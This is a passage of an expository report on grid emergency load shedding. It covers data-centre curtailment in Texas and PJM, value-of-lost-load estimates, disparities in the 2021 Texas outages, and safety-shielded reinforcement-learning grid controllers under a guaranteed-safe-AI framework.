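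Once ERCOT has used all available market services except those that respond to frequency, it can have utilities require large customers to run their backup generators or reduce load. The text the Texas Legislature passed does not permit these customers to break emissions limits. ERCOT must count the relief as firm load shedding when it adjusts market prices, so that prices still reflect the shortage. According to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy document, the provision concerns generators that can serve at least half of a site's demand and cannot export to the grid.

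ERCOT must also buy voluntary reductions from customers of 75 MW or more, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers cannot take part if they already reduce their load in response to prices or sell the grid another reliability service.

Accounts of the law differ on who faces the compulsory cuts. Utility Dive reported in June 2025 that they apply to new loads of 75 MW or more. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* ties that threshold to the paid service and applies the compulsory cuts to new transmission-voltage customers. The statute's wording supports the law firm's reading, so a site below 75 MW could also face them.

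The first provision makes it possible to cut data centres alongside everyone else, which was often impractical before, but it does not put them first in the order. It does not apply to data centres that connected before 2026. The backup provision does move data centres earlier in the order, because ERCOT can use it before it orders any neighbourhood disconnected.

In July 2026 Texas approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it reduce its load rapidly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, described the order as a possible template for other large sites. In September the state's Public Utility Commission adopted rules for connecting large loads. According to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, the commission softened its March proposal by dropping a non-refundable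 fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power.

### The emergency actions of July and October 2026

PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people and the data centres of northern Virginia, took emergency measures twice in 2026, but neither time did it order customers to be cut off against their will.

On 2 July, during a heat wave, demand reached about 163 GW, close to the record of 165.6 GW, and PJM suddenly lost a large amount of generation. It called on standby power stations, and no outages occurred. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs* that the next day PJM ordered mandatory reductions from industrial and residential customers who had agreed in advance, by contract, to cut their use in emergencies in return for payment.

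On 11 October, PJM asked the federal government for an emergency order because it expected high demand while many power stations and lines were out of service for maintenance. The order ran from 13 to 16 October and authorised PJM to have backup generators run as a last resort, either just before or during a level 3 alert, when operators cut firm load. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced these powers before they took effect, so it is not evidence that PJM used them. According to Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, PJM could direct large customers to switch to backup power.

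A site that switches to its own generator relieves the grid as much as disconnecting the same load would, but the people who rely on the site should notice nothing. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. But a generator built for rare outages may fail to start, and the order to switch then becomes an involuntary cut.

In the same week, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* that federal regulators had rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the responsibility in shortages. PJM did have temporary emergency powers over backup generators.

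### Should data centres go first?

Size is one argument for it. Reducing a single data centre by 300 MW gives as much relief as disconnecting 50 feeders that draw 6 MW each, and can be done with one instruction to one control room. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy cited by Utility Dive, expected Texas to have 35 GW of data centres by 2030, up to half of which could give some support in an emergency. Half would be 17.5 GW, not far below the 20 GW of cuts that ERCOT had ordered at the worst point in 2021.

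Supporters also appeal to fairness. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the Texas law could prevent a repeat of 2021, when homes lost power while nearby industrial loads kept running. NRG has an interest in the law, which analysts expected to give independent power producers more regulatory certainty. But the argument doesn't depend on him, because a data centre with working generators can keep running, while a household without heating in a freeze has few alternatives.

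Data centre operators can reply that their equipment is sensitive and worth billions. Kavulla accepted this argument for the paid service, which he thought should never involve cuts without notice. Some operators were open to reducing their load or using generators, while others resisted. A sudden cut can also harm the grid, as the voltage disturbances in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 showed. If a 1,000 MW site can only switch off completely, using it to cover a 300 MW shortage would cut 700 MW more than needed.

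A more basic objection is that "data centre" does not describe what a site does. One may mine cryptocurrency while another runs an ambulance service's computers. Great Britain protects data centres that are vital to essential services and puts the rest in the rota. California's older test of whether a site can run its critical activities on its own generators for an hour seems a better basis for deciding who is cut first than the type of building. But the test needs reliable inspection. The commission exempted hospitals from it because the state's minimum standards for their generators did not make the supply safe enough.

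## What an outage costs and on whom it falls

Choosing whom to cut first requires an estimate of how much each customer would lose. Economists call this the value of lost load and usually express it per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity not supplied. Regulators use it mainly to decide how much to spend on preventing outages, but it can also serve as a weight in software that selects which feeders to disconnect.

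### How economists put a price on lost electricity

Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for ERCOT, describes four methods of estimating this value. In surveys, customers state what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what it would cost them. Studies of market behaviour measure what customers spend on protection such as backup generators. Economic models divide the value of an activity by the electricity it uses, so the estimate for an industry that produces $5 million of output from 1,000 MWh is $5,000 per MWh. The consultancy CEPA used a model of this kind for ACER and counted lost leisure time as the loss to households. The fourth method collects the costs of past outages.

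Brattle chose a survey. It asked households whether they would pay a stated one-off fee for a service that kept their power on through a particular outage, and followed some answers with a higher or lower fee. The average household would pay $7.03 to avoid losing power for an hour. It uses about 1.8 kilowatts, so it would miss 0.0018 MWh, which gives roughly $3,900 per MWh. Businesses estimated their own losses, such as missed sales and spoiled goods. These are the rounded results in 2024 dollars per MWh, for an outage on a weekday afternoon without warning:

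| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | Average for the ERCOT grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,960 | $667,000 | $22,700 | $35,700 |
| 4 hours | $2,040 | $253,000 | $8,060 | $13,300 |
| 8 hours | $1,410 | $196,000 | $6,510 | $10,400 |
| 16 hours | $1,090 | $239,000 | $9,460 | $13,600 |

The one-hour average depends heavily on which customers the analyst counts. Small businesses use only 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the average, because a shop that draws less than 2 kilowatts can lose over $1,200. Staff at the Texas utility commission wanted to give these businesses less weight and use $30,000 per MWh, but Utility Dive reported that the commissioners were comfortable with the higher figure. Leaving out customers on the transmission grid, whom utilities rarely cut, would raise the average to $61,394.

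NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* estimated the value at £23,271 per MWh, close to the £23,575 (in 2025 prices) from a 2011 study. Customers now want less compensation for a short power cut, but they also use less electricity, so the value per MWh has hardly changed. Dividing by electricity use can also reverse a comparison between seasons. Suppose a household would want £20 for a winter cut in which it loses 1 kilowatt-hour, and £12 for a summer cut in which it loses half as much. The winter cut is worse for the household, but its value per MWh is £20,000, against £24,000 in summer. NERA found this pattern in its own results and questions whether anyone should quote the value per MWh at all.

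### What an average hides

In the Texas survey, the total loss grows much more slowly than the length of the outage. A household would pay $30.83 to avoid a day without power and $43.60 to avoid three days. Brattle warns against using these estimates for long outages directly to plan for disasters, because fewer people answered those questions and respondents may have had little experience of such outages.

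The 2021 Texas emergency suggests how misleading these household estimates could be. At $43.60 per household, three days without power would cost 4.5 million households less than $200 million. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of the storm at $80–200 billion. Even the lower end is about 400 times the household total, though the range includes damage and business losses that the household figure was not meant to cover.

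Respondents also probably did not consider the risk of death. Of the deaths in the state's final count, 65% involved extreme cold, 10% the worsening of a chronic illness and 8% carbon monoxide poisoning, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*.

Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), a report for a British network company, adds ten harms to the standard British value because that value is based on scenarios of up to four hours. The additions include spoiled food, lost work and closed pharmacies. For a highly vulnerable household with an electric car charger, a five-day outage comes to £2,304, of which the standard value covers only £835. But the method prices the health risk from lost heating at £5 a day for this household, and the inability to charge a car at £35 a day. Those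 may be fair averages, but it would be dangerous to use them to judge whether a particular patient can go without power.

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A family that can spare only $5 may be in more danger during a freeze than one that would spend $50. Willingness to pay also reflects medical need only partly. In Brattle's results, households that needed electricity for health reasons would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the difference faded as outages grew longer, even though longer outages are more likely to drain a patient's batteries. Long outages and medical dependence often coincide. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability*, which used hourly data from 2,447 US counties, found that many counties in Louisiana and Arkansas had both frequent outages of at least eight hours and high use of medical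 equipment.

Business losses have a similar gap. The average infrastructure site in the survey, a category that includes refineries and data centres, would lose $50,180 in an outage, while a health or social care site would lose $3,589. These figures exclude losses to patients, so a utility that ranked sites by them would protect a data centre before a clinic.

Advance warning lowers the cost of a one-hour outage from $1,268 to $703 for a small business and from $7,413 to $5,347 for a larger one. But nearly half of households said warning would have to come at least eight hours ahead to make a significant difference, and an operator who has to cut load within minutes can't give that much notice.

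Texas considers more than average cost. Its reliability standard, in the Texas Administrative Code, allows one expected loss-of-load event in ten years. It also requires events to last less than 12 hours and stay small enough for companies to rotate the outages safely, with a 1% tolerance for exceeding either limit.

### Three feeders and three rules

Planners can write load shedding as an optimisation problem:

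Minimise the sum over all feeders i and hours t of wᵢ · uᵢₜ

Here uᵢₜ is the energy that feeder i does not receive in hour t, and wᵢ is the weight on each MWh. The weight can be the value of lost load or a judgement about medical need and public safety. In any solution, generation and imports must match the remaining load plus losses, and line flows and voltages must stay within their limits. If the utility can only switch whole feeders, uᵢₜ is either zero or the feeder's entire demand.

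Suppose feeders A, B and C each draw 10 MW, and the grid is 10 MW short for 12 hours. One feeder must therefore be off at any given time. The weights are $2,000 per MWh for A, $3,000 for B and $6,000 for C.

| Rule | Hours off: A, B, C | Total loss | Largest loss on one feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total cost | 12, 0, 0 | $240,000 | $240,000 (A) |
| Equal rotation | 4, 4, 4 | $440,000 | $240,000 (C) |
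| Smallest loss for the worst-off feeder | 6, 4, 2 | $360,000 | $120,000 (all three) |

The rules produce different results. Rotation gives everyone equal hours without power but not equal losses. Here, C loses as much under rotation as A does under the least-cost rule. Minimising the largest loss does better than rotation in both money columns, but leaves A without power for six hours instead of four. It also works only if the weights are right, while rotation needs none.

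Planners can also limit the longest outage and then minimise cost. The first steps towards equality are cheap:

| Longest outage allowed | Hours off: A, B, C | Total loss | Increase over least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12, 0, 0 | $240,000 | – |
| 8 hours | 8, 4, 0 | $280,000 | 17% |
| 6 hours | 6, 6, 0 | $300,000 | 25% |
| 4 hours | 4, 4, 4 | $440,000 | 83% |

Cutting the longest outage from 12 hours to six adds $60,000 to the total cost, because it only moves hours from A to B. Cutting it further to four hours adds another $140,000, because some of the outage hours must then fall on C, where each hour costs most.

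These weights stay constant however long a feeder is off, although the real harm changes with duration. An optimiser minimising cost with Brattle's figures would leave one residential feeder off for 12 hours rather than rotate four-hour cuts among three identical ones. The single long outage costs $25.52 per household on that feeder. The rotation costs $14.48 per household on each of the three feeders, or $43.44 for one household on each.

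Harm that grows faster as an outage goes on has the opposite effect. Suppose A's loss in the example jumps from $2,000 to $7,000 per MWh after eight hours, about the point at which California's regulator considers cold dangerous. Keeping A off for all 12 hours now costs $440,000, while switching to B after eight costs $280,000. The least-cost rule then splits the outage between A and B without a separate fairness requirement. Estimating the cost of long outages accurately may therefore matter more than the choice between rules.

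### Who lost power in Texas in February 2021

Rotation broke down in Texas, and some homes went without power for days. Researchers have tried to find out who lived in them, mostly without records for individual feeders.

Shah and colleagues used night-time satellite images of the whole state. They compared the brightness of squares about 450 metres across on four storm nights with their brightness over the preceding year, and classed a square as dark if its light fell far enough below normal. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the Austin utility's counts, but missed about a quarter of the places around Houston where sensors had recorded outages. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a telephone survey of 753 households in eight metropolitan areas.

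Two other teams studied Harris County, which includes Houston. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used mobile phone activity because the team could not obtain detailed outage data. *Understanding the disparate impacts of the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared a satellite image from 1 a.m. on 16 February with one from nine days earlier.

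| Study | Race and ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 33% of people lost power in areas with the highest minority shares, 18–19% in mostly white areas | No clear difference in the raw figures; after adjustment, the odds rose 7.8% per extra $10,000 of household income |
| Grineski and colleagues | Adjusted average of 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 for white ones; no significant difference for Hispanic ones | No significant difference |
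| Lee and colleagues | Median Black share of 20% in the worst-hit areas, 12% countywide; median Hispanic share of 44% against 38% | Median income of $40,853 in the worst-hit areas, $56,429 countywide |
| Zhou and colleagues | No significant difference | Areas in the richest fifth lost the most light, about 13% |

The results on income conflict even within Harris County, and neither county study measured lost power directly. Phone activity can fall because people leave home, and Zhou and colleagues considered phone data too uncertain to use during the outages. Their own image can't distinguish a home that lost power for an hour from one that lost it for three days. That is a serious limitation because neighbourhoods probably differed mainly in how long they were without power. A University of Houston survey (2021) found that 91% of the county's residents lost power at some point, for 49 hours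 on average.

The survey by Grineski and colleagues is the most useful on this point because it measured how long outages lasted. But respondents were recalling the outage five months later, and the sample included only 81 Black householders. Households with children also reported longer outages than those without (45.7 hours versus 34.3).

The evidence of a racial difference is stronger than the evidence on income, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In 2021 UMass Amherst announced an early finding from the satellite work that areas with a high minority share were four times as likely to have lost power. In the published paper, the figure was 1.5–3 times. The estimate changed substantially when the researchers controlled for county, so part of the difference was between counties. Poverty does not seem to explain the racial difference. Among the wealthiest areas, the model predicted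 a 70–80% likelihood of an outage where the minority share was high and 30–35% where residents were predominantly white.

### Is a technical rule neutral in effect?

Utilities said they had chosen feeders on technical grounds. A spokesperson for Oncor, the largest distribution company in Texas, said that the location of controlled outages depended on technical factors and that it was false to claim wealthy Dallas neighbourhoods had kept their power, according to E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* reported Austin Energy's explanation that some areas had more outages because they had no critical loads. The Texas Tribune (2021) likewise reported that power stayed on in Austin neighbourhoods that shared circuits with hospitals and similar sites.

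A rule like this can have unequal effects even if nobody considers who lives where. Suppose a city has two districts with 100 equal feeders each. The utility exempts 50 feeders in the first district and 20 in the second because they serve hospitals or other critical sites. If it must keep 40 feeders off for a day and rotates the cut evenly among the 130 that aren't exempt, each of those loses power for about 7.4 hours. Averaged over all feeders, the first district loses power for 3.7 hours and the second for 5.9. The second district's average is 60% higher because fewer of its feeders serve critical sites.

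Shared feeders probably explain only part of what happened in Texas. Shah and colleagues found that having a critical facility in an area reduced the odds of an outage by 16%, too little to account for the racial difference. The true effect may be larger, because feeders do not follow census boundaries and a hospital can protect homes in the next area. Storm damage, older equipment and differences in how much each utility had to cut could also have contributed. None of the four studies shows that anyone selected feeders by race, and Shah and colleagues say they do not offer a causal explanation.

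A rule that minimises economic loss is open to the same objection. In the three-feeder example, suppose A's weight is only $2,000 per MWh because its residents are poor, but the harm they suffer is worth $6,000 per MWh. The optimiser still cuts A for 12 hours and calculates a loss of $240,000. The actual harm is $720,000, twice what it would have been if the utility had cut B. A utility can therefore apply its rule neutrally without the result being neutral.

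Better switching would help with shared feeders. *Enhancing power system resilience to extreme weather events*, which draws on interviews with 14 Texas utilities, recommends dividing circuits into sections to improve load shedding. If the city in the example could keep power on at its critical sites while rotating outages among everyone else, and those sites made up little of the load, customers in both districts would lose power for about 4.8 hours.

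## Learning-based controllers in grid emergencies

An under-frequency relay acts within a fraction of a second, but it measures only one substation and always opens the same feeders. An optimisation program can compare every feeder on the grid, but it may not finish before generators start to disconnect. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to combine speed with a view of the whole grid by doing most of the computing beforehand. They train a neural network on simulated emergencies, so that in a real one it would only have to convert the latest measurements into an action, which takes milliseconds.

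### What a learned controller could add

A learned controller could match the location, size and timing of load cuts to the disturbance. Location matters especially when voltage is the problem. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* that under-voltage relays at different substations do not coordinate, which can disconnect customers unnecessarily.

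Always shedding load at the same location can also be wrong. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulates two attacks on the stability of a 14-bus test grid and disconnects the load at the same bus in both cases. The grid recovered from one attack, but disconnecting the load made the other worse.

A controller could also act before an emergency. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes one that keeps line loadings within limits and steers the grid towards conditions in which power swings die out faster. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that doing nothing is often best when the grid is far from its limits, but that the choice of action is crucial near an overload. A good average score over a simulated year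 may therefore be a poor measure of how a controller handles the few hours when the grid is close to overload.

Some events are too fast for any controller, however good its algorithm. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) examines overvoltage on several test grids. In one simulated event, disconnecting a load pushed the voltage at a power plant past its relay's threshold within 5 milliseconds, while the fastest available equipment needed 20 milliseconds to start responding. A better algorithm can help in another of the events, where having plants absorb an extra 73 Mvar of reactive power prevented all four disconnections.

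### Learning to cut load in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The trained rule that turns observations into actions is called a policy. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) reported that their policy acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional under-voltage relay.

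The 2021 experiment by Vu and colleagues shows how such training works. On the 39-bus test grid, the policy observes the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three of them. At each step it can cut up to 20% of the original load at each of those three. After a short circuit, voltages have to recover to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The reward at each step is

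Reward = −c₁ · (voltage shortfalls) − c₂ · (load cut) − c₃ · (invalid actions)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights that the designers choose. An invalid action is an attempt to cut load that is already off. If any voltage is still below 95% four seconds after the fault clears, the policy loses 1,000 points instead.

The team trained the policy on nine scenarios, combining three fault locations with three fault durations, including zero. The training program makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, runs the simulations with each variant, and shifts the parameters towards the variants that scored best. It repeats this many times.

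Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues warned in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) that reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee safety. In 2021 they therefore added a penalty to the reward that grows without limit as a voltage approaches its required minimum. In a test with a 0.15-second fault, voltages under their previous policy missed the deadline for recovering to 90% of normal at three buses and the deadline for 95% at two. The new policy met every deadline, and it also did better after a fault at a location that was not in the training set.

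This evidence has two weaknesses. The paper compares voltages but not the amount of load each policy cut, so the faster recovery may have cost more customers their supply. The penalty also depends only on the distance from the limit:

Penalty = c₄ / (V − limit)²

With a limit of 0.7, voltages of 0.9 and 0.5 both give 25 · c₄. If a fault has already pushed the voltage below the limit, this term penalises the initial rise back towards the limit, and the rest of the reward has to outweigh that penalty. Vu and colleagues argue that a policy with a bounded reward will almost surely respect the limits, but a voltage can jump across a limit between two time steps, and nothing checks the policy's actions after training.

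Any policy also inherits the errors of the simulator it was trained on. In South Australia in 2016, the grid operator's models left out the setting that made wind farms disconnect after repeated voltage dips. A policy trained on those models would have learned to rely on generators that were about to disconnect. A simulated load cut of 13% at a bus may also be impossible on a real grid, where breakers switch whole feeders. If those feeders are exporting solar power, disconnecting them removes supply instead of load.

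### The shedding order inside the reward

The weight c₂ is the same for every megawatt cut, regardless of location, so customers lose power according to how much their disconnection helps the voltage. The designers let the controller cut load at only three buses, so it never disconnects customers at the others.

Suppose a controller can restore the voltage by cutting 30 MW in a northern district or 40 MW in a southern one. Many residents of the northern district depend on medical equipment.

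| Option | Cost if every MW counts as 1 | Cost if a northern MW counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 30 MW in the north | 30 | 60 |
| Cut 40 MW in the south | 40 | 40 |
| Cut nobody and leave the voltage low | 50 | 50 |

The policy learns to cut power to the north when the weights are equal and to the south when one weight is doubled. If the designers set the penalty for low voltage at 25 instead of 50, the policy sheds no load and leaves the grid at risk. A utility that adopts such a controller therefore adopts a shedding order, even if nobody wrote one down.

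Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, trained a policy to stop cascades by deliberately opening lines. After each round of failures, the policy takes as input which lines are in service and how heavily each is loaded, then either opens one line or does nothing. In past cascades, rounds were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, so the method is aimed at the slow early phase, before the final collapse.

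The policy loses 1 point if the cascade continues for another round and about 1 point for each line that fails. It also loses up to 1 point for dropped load, equal to the fraction of the remaining load that the grid drops in that round. Dropping half of the remaining load therefore carries a penalty of 0.5 points, about half the penalty for losing a single line. The policy loses 100 points if the power-flow calculation fails completely, which the simulator treats as a system failure.

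Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 random cascades on a 118-bus test grid, both with the learned policy and without any intervention. The policy clearly reduced the number of failed lines and rounds of failures, but it reduced lost load only slightly. They attribute this to lost load contributing little to the reward. They had meant to balance the reward terms so that none would dominate, and the low priority this gave to customers was unintended.

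Designers can instead make the shedding order explicit. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load a criticality value between 0 and 1 and sheds the least critical loads first. The value can change as an outage lengthens, so it could reflect the growing danger to a home without heating. Somebody still has to choose the values, but a regulator or a patients' group could read them and object.

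### A shield that checks each action

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks an action just before the controller carries it out. It doesn't depend on how well the policy has learned, only on whether the check is sound. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests one that works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as opening a line.
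2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
3. It compares the most heavily loaded line with a threshold of 98% of the line's limit.
4. If the line stays below the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it with "do nothing".

The tests forced a line out of service on a 14-bus grid and ran for up to 200 steps. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
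|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | – |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-layer policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The simple policy survived three times as long with the shield. Lines still reached 114% of their limit, even though the shield rejected every action predicted to take a line above 98%. This is probably because the shield replaced rejected actions with doing nothing, which doesn't relieve lines that an outage may have already overloaded.

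Such a shield can even block an improvement. Suppose an outage leaves a line at 130% of its limit, and the best available action would bring it down to 110%. The shield rejects the action because 110% is still above the threshold, so the line stays at 130%. In the cascade model that Zhou and colleagues use, a line has a 60% chance of failing in the next round at 130% and a 20% chance at 110%, so rejecting the action triples the risk that the line fails in that round.

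The main text of Malik's paper describes a better rule, in which the shield looks for the safe action closest to the rejected one, but according to the appendix, the experiments used "do nothing" instead. The paper is also weak evidence because it still has placeholder text where figures should be, and because the policy without a shield survived all 200 steps on the larger test grid too, with a peak loading of 88%.

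The controller in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces unsafe actions instead of cancelling them. It sets the output of a battery that supports grid frequency. Some settings can make the battery's power electronics interact badly with the grid and become unstable. A neural network trained on measurements classifies each setting as stable or unstable. If the policy selects an unstable setting, the controller searches for the nearest stable one, and it always keeps one known stable setting to search from.

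They report no violations, but the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. It also covers only stability, and a setting that is stable for the battery can still supply too little power to stop the frequency from falling.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the grid may approach a boundary, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets closer. Let h measure how far the grid is inside its safe range. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

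dh/dt ≥ −a · h

where a is a positive constant. When h is large, it may shrink quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so a grid that starts inside the safe range stays there as long as the condition holds.

The earlier 10 GW grid, which suddenly loses 1.6 GW, shows how this works. Suppose it has batteries that can respond instantly, and the safe range ends at 49.0 Hz, where load shedding starts. Then h is f − 49.0. If the batteries supply u gigawatts, frequency falls at 0.625 · (1.6 − u) Hz per second. With a equal to 1 per second, the condition requires:

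| Frequency | Fastest fall allowed | Battery power required |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 1.0 Hz/s | 0 |
| 49.5 Hz | 0.5 Hz/s | 0.8 GW |
| 49.2 Hz | 0.2 Hz/s | 1.28 GW |
| 49.0 Hz | 0 | 1.6 GW |

A safety filter applies this condition to the commands of an ordinary controller. At each moment it finds the permitted action closest to the command, so it leaves the command unchanged while the grid is well inside the safe range.

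The guarantee fails if the batteries cannot supply enough power. If they can supply only 1.0 GW, no available action satisfies the condition below 49.375 Hz. Frequency then keeps falling at 0.375 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz about two seconds after the loss. Frequency would have taken 2.7 seconds to reach that level if the batteries had gone to full power immediately. Because the filter intervenes as little as possible at first, governors have less time to open their valves.

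Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, give an exact test for this problem. For each safety condition, they set every input to its most helpful permitted value. If the condition fails even then, no action can satisfy it. Their filter then relaxes the condition by an amount called slack, ξ, and solves

Minimise |u − u₀|² + κ · |ξ|²

where u₀ is the original command and κ is the penalty on slack. This always has a solution, but the finite penalty means that the filter gives up a little safety even when it has enough power. In the battery example with κ at 100 and an original command of zero, it would supply 0.78 GW at 49.5 Hz instead of the required 0.8.

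The method also limits how far the grid can leave the safe range, provided the slack stays below a known bound. In the battery example, the slack does not stay below such a bound. With 1.0 GW of batteries at full output, the condition requires a slack of at least 0.375 Hz per second at 49.0 Hz and 0.575 Hz per second at 48.8 Hz, and the required slack keeps growing until something else stops the frequency from falling. If a filter enforces several limits at once, the penalties and the units of measurement also determine which limit it relaxes most.

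Albustami and colleagues certified their method for forecast errors on two standard test grids. Their proofs cover only smooth changes between switching events, on a grid that is within its safe range when the filter starts. In a cascade, breakers open every few seconds or faster and the grid may already be outside that range, so the proofs are more useful for preventing an emergency than for managing one.

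Computing the ideal correction also requires data from the whole grid. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, approximate it with filters that use only the frequency and its rate of change at each inverter. They calculate how far measurement errors, delays and changing load can move the result from the ideal correction. Their basic proof assumes that inverters can deliver whatever power the filters request, and they separately analyse how far frequency strays when the inverters can't. The safety correction in *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) may likewise call for more power than the generators can produce.

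### When no action passes the check

These designs respond very differently when every available action is bad:

| Design | Check before acting | Response if no action passes |
|---|---|---|
| Malik | One-step simulation of line loading | Does nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Classifier of stable battery settings | Relies on a known stable setting, which has to exist |
| Albustami and colleagues | Barrier condition within equipment limits | Relaxes the limit at a penalty |
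| Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese | Barrier condition from local measurements | Supplies what power it has; frequency may leave the safe range |
| Vu and colleagues (2021) | None | Carries out whatever the policy chooses |
| Zhou and colleagues | None, though they recommend one | Carries out the policy's choice, which may be to do nothing |

Doing nothing is a sensible default when the grid is healthy and the proposed action is dangerous. When the grid is already failing, doing nothing is a poor default, and relaxing a limit is better because the filter still acts to reduce the violation. But the filter can only use the equipment it controls, so one that controls only batteries cannot disconnect customers, however low the frequency falls.

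Under-frequency relays would still act as a backstop to all of these controllers, without anyone having to hand control to them. But they can only shed load from feeders that still carry it. If a policy had already disconnected those feeders to correct a voltage problem, the relays would have less to cut. This happened in Texas in 2021, when companies used reserved feeders for manual outages. None of the responses in the table alerts an operator, who may be the only one able to reduce exports or call for help from a neighbouring grid.

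### From test grids to control rooms

According to Malik, the use of reinforcement learning in real power systems is still limited because of strict safety requirements, poor performance in rare disturbances and the difficulty of moving a policy to an unfamiliar grid. Vu, Zhou and Malik all ran their experiments on simulated grids. Relays and human operators responded to the recent emergencies in Iberia and on PJM's grid.

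Giving advice is the least demanding role for a learned controller. Zhou and colleagues present theirs as a tool that could recommend actions to operators, and they want rules or a quick power-flow calculation to check any high-stakes action first. An operator would have time to consider a recommendation in the 10 to 20 minutes between rounds of failures. Such a tool might have helped FirstEnergy in Ohio in 2003, but only if it had not depended on the same computers as the failed alarms.

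In routine automatic control, a learned policy could adjust equipment continuously without disconnecting anyone. Liu and colleagues' battery controller is an example. A bad command can still do harm, but the battery's rating limits the size of the command, and the grid's ordinary reserves and relays remain in place.

Emergency action is the hardest role for a learned controller to fill. A controller that disconnected customers automatically would probably need the same review under NERC's rules as a remedial action scheme. Reviewers can read a conventional scheme's decision table row by row, but a neural network has no such table, so its owner would have to support it with simulations alone. Retraining the network might also count as changing the scheme and require a new review.

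Engineers can avoid part of this problem by using a learned policy only for ideas. On the 118-bus grid, Zhou and colleagues' policy chose to do nothing more often than anything else, and when it did act, it favoured a small group of lines. The researchers suggest that operators watch those lines more closely and install automatic equipment there. Planners could then study the same lines in detail and write a conventional decision table for them.

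## Writing a safety specification when every action does some harm

A shield or safety filter enforces a condition that someone must first write. That condition is difficult to write for a controller that may disconnect customers, because in a severe enough shortage every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. A rule that simply forbids harm would then exclude every action.

### A model, a specification and a proof

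*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general framework for checking AI systems against such rules. In this framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

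For a power grid, the world model would include how a shortage lowers frequency, how much each line can carry and how quickly reserves respond. A specification could require frequency to stay between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. The verifier would have to show that the controller keeps it there after every loss of generation that the model allows. Testing can't show this because the cases are endless. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. Zhou and colleagues tested their learned policy on 1,000 simulated cascades, which would probably rank near the bottom.

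Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, gives two example requirements for a grid: voltage must never drop below a set level, and the grid must always have a set number of minutes of backup power. He wrote weeks after the Iberian blackout, before investigators had established its cause. Voltage was too high in that blackout, so a controller could have met his voltage requirement right up to the collapse. He meant the requirement only as an illustration, but a real specification can just as easily omit an important failure.

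### ARIA's backup policy and its change of plan

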